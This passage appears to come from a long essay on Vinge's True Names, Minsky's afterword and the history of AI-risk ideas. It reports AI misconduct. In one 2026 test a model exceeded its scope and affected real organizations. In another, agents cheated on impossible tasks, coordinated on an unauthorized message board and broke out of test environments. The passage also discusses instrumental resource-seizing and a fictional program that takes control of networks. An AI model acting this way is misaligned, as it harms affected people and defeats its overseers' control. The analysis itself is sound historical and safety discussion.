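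His evidence is weaker for wishes than for skills, though. A walker who can't explain how she turns left may still know that she wants to go left. Minsky also says that the mind must have some sort of administration, with higher levels that manage plans and goals, because otherwise its parts would fall into anarchy. If so, a person might have a fairly definite wish at those higher levels and be able to state it. To extend his argument to wishes, Minsky needs to show that our goals, like our movements, come from machinery hidden from us, but he offers only a remark that people often act on motives they don't suspect. That is surely true often enough to make the risk real, but it doesn't show that nobody ever knows what they want.

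### Simulated people

Minsky then asks how closely simulated life in a machine could resemble ordinary life. He thinks it could be "very much the same", because people already live in a world that their brains construct. A table, for example, is physically a group of molecules that certain forces hold near one another, and the mind adds the idea that it is for putting things on. In this sense, he says, each of us already knows what it is like to be simulated by a computer.

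Minsky expects readers to object that they don't feel like machines. He replies that someone who isn't a machine can't say how being one feels, and that someone who is a machine needn't know it, just as driving a car doesn't teach you how engines work. He also expects the objection that nobody could build anything on the scale of the brain, which has billions of cells with thousands of connections each. He sympathizes, but points out that memory had become about ten thousand times cheaper since 1960, when a million bits cost a million dollars. Most of the knowledge needed to make such machines intelligent was still missing.

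The reply about feelings shows that not feeling like a machine is no evidence against being one, but it gives no positive reason to think that a brain is a kind of computer. A reader who already doubts this will not accept that anyone has yet been simulated. According to Abbate, the logical extension of the argument is that there is no real difference between an ordinary mind, the merged minds of the two warlocks and an intelligent program. That claim is stronger than Minsky's, which concerned only how similar the two kinds of life could be.

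Minsky says still less about whether Erythrina's copy would be Erythrina. He wonders whether simulated people would be "genuine extensions" of the originals, or new "person-things" that resemble them through a structural coincidence. He imagines that Erythrina invites Roger to join her and that the two enormous beings fall in love, and he asks what they would have in common with the people they came from. He says we would first have to know what those people were, but since they are fictional, he turns to the rest of us and never returns to the question.

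Minsky's theory makes copying a person harder. If a person is a society of parts that can't read one another, someone has to decide which parts a copy must include, and the conscious part is badly placed to judge. When Erythrina assures Pollack that the thing growing in the kernel is "truly me", she is relying on the kind of self-knowledge that Minsky distrusts. She might transfer everything she was aware of and leave out whatever made her give up power over the world.

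### What a program does and how it works

Two of Minsky's claims are in tension. He looks forward to a time when people needn't understand the details of programs, because he thinks users care about what a program does and not how it works. A page later, he warns against escaping the responsibility of understanding how our wishes will come true.

The two are consistent if the first describes what users care about and the second describes what they need to know. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" cared only about the result. But his son's death was also a result, and the father could have foreseen it only if he had known how the talisman would get the money. Knowing how a program works is often the only way to predict everything it will do.

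Minsky's picture of the mind also shows when it is safe not to know how something works. People walk without knowing how, and begin to form theories about walking only after injuring a leg. They can safely wait because the machinery for walking has evolved over, by his estimate, four hundred million years, and because a stumble seldom does lasting harm. A new program has no such history, and if it is powerful, its first failure may leave no time to form theories.

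Minsky describes these dangers but proposes no safeguard. He doesn't say who should check the code written by a program that understands intentions, or how anyone might limit a program that improves itself. He goes straight on to Erythrina's copy and closes by recommending research on how to make machines intelligent.

By 2026 much of his forecast about programming has come true. People describe in ordinary English what they want a program to do, and an AI model writes it, though still in programming languages that a specialist can read. Leaving the means to the model has also caused real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and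 the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and some similar incidents to lapses in operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The testers had chosen the task themselves, so the case is closer to the Sorcerer's Apprentice than to a machine with motives of its own.

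## The 2001 reissue and later readers

The novella's early readers cared more about its false names and shared virtual world than about the Mailman. Several were programmers and designers who tried to build what Vinge had described, and the 2001 volume printed their essays before the story. People worried about AI later quoted Minsky's afterword but paid little attention to the novella.

### A volume of older essays

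*True Names* had been out of print for years when The New York Times reported in August 2001 that Tor Books would reissue it that December. Frenkel edited the volume and wrote a preface. Vinge's introduction dates from August 1999.

A library record for *True Names by Vernor Vinge and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier* (2001) gives these contributors, "among others":

- Danny Hillis, who founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines
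- Timothy C. May, a former Intel scientist
- Marvin Minsky
- Chip Morningstar and F. Randall Farmer, who designed the online world Habitat
- Mark Pesce, who helped create VRML, a format for three-dimensional graphics on the web
- Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement

Abbate also discusses an essay by Leonard Foner, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab.

Much of this material was already old when the reissue appeared in 2001. Foner's essay dates from 1995, May's from 1996 and Pesce's from 1999. May's essay is 54 pages long and the essay on Habitat is 48, so together they are longer than the novella.

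None of the new essays that Abbate describes discusses how a security program came to threaten its owners. Her discussion of artificial intelligence draws only on Minsky's essay, which was seventeen years old when the volume came out. Foner researched software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, but he focused on whether they protected people's privacy. Pesce comes closest, because he considers what the two warlocks become. He calls them "decidedly post-human", since their tools give them power over the real world as well as the virtual one. But he treats this as a promise, and thinks Vinge meant superhuman intelligence to reach everybody eventually.

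### May, Foner and the power to hide

May read *True Names* in 1986. It fitted with the work of the cryptographer David Chaum, whose ideas convinced May that people could build an untraceable digital economy, "a cryptographically based version of Vinge's True Names". May wrote that the novella and Chaum's work led him to publish "The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" in 1988, which uses Vinge's term "True Name". He later became a central member of the Cypherpunks, a mailing list that started in 1992. Its members developed and promoted digital money and anonymous remailers, which forward email without revealing the sender, and they encouraged newcomers to read the novella.

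May wanted pseudonyms that would last for years and that nobody could forge or trace. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. The owner of a pseudonym signs each message with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the same key signed them all, but the signature doesn't identify the owner. May thought the owners would behave reasonably well because they would not want to lose a reputation that had taken a long time to build. Abbate points out that the Coven already works like this, since its members have come to trust one another, up to a point, over several years.

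The plot does not support the scheme very well, however. The government catches Pollack without breaking any encryption. The Mailman recruits people who know it only by its messages and take it for a living being. A signature would have shown them that every message came from the same correspondent, but not whether it was a person or what it intended.

Abbate makes a different objection, that May misreads the story's politics. May called his ideal anarcho-capitalist, meaning that markets and private agreements would replace the state. She replies that Vinge doesn't particularly favour capitalism and that his heroes have little respect for private property. Power in the story belongs to whoever has the hardware and the skill, which she considers closer to technocracy than to anarchy. She is right about the story, in which the state survives and Pollack ends up repairing its databases. But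 in the passages she quotes, May is mostly describing an economy he hoped to see, and he may not have meant that Vinge endorsed it.

Abbate's criticism of the ideal itself is stronger. The Cypherpunks preferred technical solutions to laws, and she argues that this gives power to technologists whose agendas nobody has examined. May, who was open about his agenda, had "very little faith in democracy" and liked crypto anarchy partly because it would put people's dealings beyond the reach of "the mob". Erythrina, who is beyond the government's reach at the end of the novella, shows what this could mean in practice.

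Foner also wanted the public to have strong cryptography, but he read the novella as a warning about the state. He thought that without cryptography people would live in "a panopticon of unimaginable proportions", a reference to the prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. He reported that some people saw private conversation, like the right to bear arms, as a last defence against oppression. Unlike May, he thought the important questions were political ones about who gets to use cryptography and who gets to break it. His view is closer to the world Vinge describes, where the warlocks have excellent encryption but the government can still take away their licences.

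### Habitat and virtual reality

Morningstar and Farmer, who designed Habitat, acknowledge their debt to Vinge as clearly as May does. Lucasfilm Games created Habitat, an early commercial online world for many players, in 1985. Its designers wrote that "computer hacker science fiction", and *True Names* in particular, had inspired it, and they put Vinge's face on the game's money. Players could pick up and use simple objects, and everyone else present saw the results, which helped make the world feel like a shared place. The designers also learned that the people in a virtual world, and what they do to one another, matter more than the technology that runs it. The Other Plane in *True Names*, with its narrow stream of cues, rests on a similar idea.

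Pesce wrote that he was one of the people who had "dedicated their professional careers to realize Vinge's vision". When The New York Times profiled Vinge in 2001, Pesce was also helping to write a screenplay of the novella, which had been under option for five years. In his essay he defends the warlocks' magic as the right way to think about virtual reality. He argues that an object in cyberspace has its properties only because the people there believe in it and want it to exist, and that a spell is no more childish a metaphor than the trash can on a computer's desktop. The comparison with the trash can is fair and agrees with Minsky's account of icons. But the claim about belief doesn't fit the Coven's castle, whose walls would stop an intruder whatever he believed.

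The evidence of influence is weaker in other cases. Hillis invented the Connection Machine, a supercomputer with many processors working at once, in 1983. In a 1992 article he recommended *True Names* to readers curious about what virtual worlds might be like. Abbate notes that he never said the novella had inspired his machine, so the recommendation shows only that he admired it. The geographer Jeremy Crampton has traced the idea behind Google Earth back to the cyberspace of Vinge and Gibson, but this is only a resemblance between ideas, and the engineers could have gotten theirs elsewhere. Kelly reported that many internet veterans said the novella had shaped their views on how to govern the internet. That is plausible given May's example, though Kelly's remark doesn't show which policies the novella affected.

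### Abbate on rogue software

Writing around 2010, Abbate compared the novella with what had happened since. Networked computing was everywhere in rich countries, strong encryption was legal and easy to get, and researchers were developing interfaces that read brain signals. The only technical element that seemed "nowhere near achievement" was self-aware programs that had their own desires and could act spontaneously. She also thought that few people feared an attack by such software. People worried instead about identity theft, companies that misused their data, and what might happen to their children online.

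The novella's early readers shared those priorities, which helps explain why they wrote so little about the Mailman. Nobody has settled whether any program is self-aware, but AI models now carry out long tasks without instructions for each step, and they sometimes do things that nobody asked for, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the UK test. Such software can do damage without being self-aware. Governments now test for this risk, and many researchers work almost entirely on it.

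### The afterword as an early warning

Some of those researchers looked for their predecessors. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, from 1863 to 1993. Luke Muehlhauser is a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His timeline lists Minsky's afterword only as further reading under Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, which he credits with showing how machines can follow a well-meant rule to a terrible result.

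The novella appears in Muehlhauser's timeline only in the title of Minsky's afterword. The timeline does include Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1*, and Muehlhauser notes that its program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Omitting the novella is defensible because he was listing only new ideas, and P-1 had already done most of what the Mailman does. Vinge added a specification that made the owners themselves a threat, but a reader could see that as a variation on Williamson.

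When a commenter asked whether the history was worth his time, Muehlhauser replied that it might reduce hero worship by showing how many people had contributed. He had also hoped to find a good idea he hadn't met elsewhere, but admitted he hadn't found one, so for him the afterword was an early example of a familiar worry.

He may have been too quick. Alignment Forum's *History of AI Risk Thought*, a wiki article based on his work, summarizes Minsky's worry as the difficulty of "expressing our true desires". The article compares this with coherent extrapolated volition, a later proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. But Minsky doubted that people have clear desires to express, which is a problem for that proposal, and the summary makes him sound as if he would support it.

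### The chess machine

Muehlhauser's later post, *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, quoted the afterword's warning about programs that make themselves more powerful. The quotation includes Williamson's robots and Colossus but stops just before HAL and the Mailman. Muehlhauser then added a second piece of evidence, from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology.

Minsky chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalled a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky talked about how small goals lead to large ones. Minsky remarked that for a baby, learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might try to turn the resources of the universe into computers.

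Chess is a good example because it is harmless and has clear rules. To play it perfectly, a machine would need to know how every possible line of play could end, and there are far too many lines for any ordinary computer to search, so more computing power would always help. To become dangerous, the machine would only need to notice that other things, including the ones people depend on, could be turned into computers. It would not need to dislike people or want power for its own sake.

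This argument goes further than the afterword. In 1984 Minsky was worried about people who deliberately build programs to grow more powerful, but nobody asks the chess machine to grow. The argument also suggests a better reading of the Mailman than Minsky's original one, which credited it with motives of its own. A program whose only goal was to protect its system would still have reasons to recruit helpers, remove anyone who might expose it and take control of a country's computers. The Mailman could therefore have been as single-minded as Erythrina says and still have behaved just as badly.

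Muehlhauser took the remark as an early version of a now standard argument, that almost any final goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources in ways that endanger people. Minsky's example doesn't quite establish that, because perfect chess has no natural stopping point, whereas a machine that had to win one game against a beginner could do it with the computer it already had. The evidence for the remark is one man's memory, published twenty-five years later. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, mentioned the discussions again and said that Minsky had told him to write up his ideas on AI safety, but did not repeat the chess remark.

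The ideas that Drexler finally wrote up partly answer the chess machine. He proposed having a powerful AI system rewrite itself as the smallest program that could still learn. The smaller program would lose its facts about the world, and with them most of its plans for acting in it. People would then teach copies of it one narrow subject each, give them fixed tasks and a fixed amount of computing, and restart them from a saved state so that they didn't accumulate knowledge. Like the Mailman's kernel, this would be a small program with a great capacity to grow, but people would control what it grew on. They would need to be careful because, as Drexler admitted, it can be very hard to judge how much a clever system could infer from the little it had seen.

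A similar example has a less certain history. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that Minsky "once suggested" that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The example isn't in the afterword. Yudkowsky (2001) had already described the same disaster in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, with the whole solar system turned into computers, and didn't mention Minsky in that passage. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. Drexler's recollection makes Minsky's authorship more likely, since the chess machine is the same argument with a different goal.

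Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, was fairly hopeful about this danger in 2001. He reasoned that to cause such a disaster, an AI that wanted the proof only because people had asked for it would have to overlook that those people would die. He thought an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system was unlikely to miss that, and that less clever ones would make smaller mistakes in the laboratory first. He considered an AI whose ultimate goal was the proof to be a separate danger.

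In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examined an incident in OpenAI's tests in which AI agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately. More than 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of the test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, noted that the agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. Minsky expected similar behavior from the chess machine, on a far larger scale. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, without an AI taking over the Earth's resources to produce it.

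### Yudkowsky and the obituaries

Vinge also influenced Yudkowsky, though apparently not through the novella's plot. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) described borrowing "True Names" from a library. He meant the collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, since he quoted its foreword. On page 47 he read Vinge's prediction that history would reach "a kind of singularity", beyond which nobody could understand the world. He decided at once that Vinge was right, and he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

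He said nothing about the Mailman, Erythrina or the battle for the network, and the book at first made him confident rather than wary. He was sure that superhuman minds would be ethical and that he would survive to become one. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but no longer thought this guaranteed human survival, because they might take people apart for their atoms for the sake of efficiency. The book that led him to these ideas also contained a story about a program that protected its system from everyone, but there is no sign that the story changed his mind.

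When Vinge died in March 2024, people remembered the novella mainly for its virtual world. The obituary in Cryptonewz (2024) described it as perhaps his best-known work and an early exploration of cyberspace and hacker culture. It also described Vinge's fiction as important for both AI and cryptocurrency, but made the connection with AI through the singularity, not the Mailman. The blogger Noah Smith went further in *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, crediting *True Names* with creating many of the now standard tropes about artificial intelligence as well as virtual worlds. That is fair for virtual worlds but gives Vinge too much credit for AI, since Ryan, Jones and Williamson had already written about machines that escaped human control.
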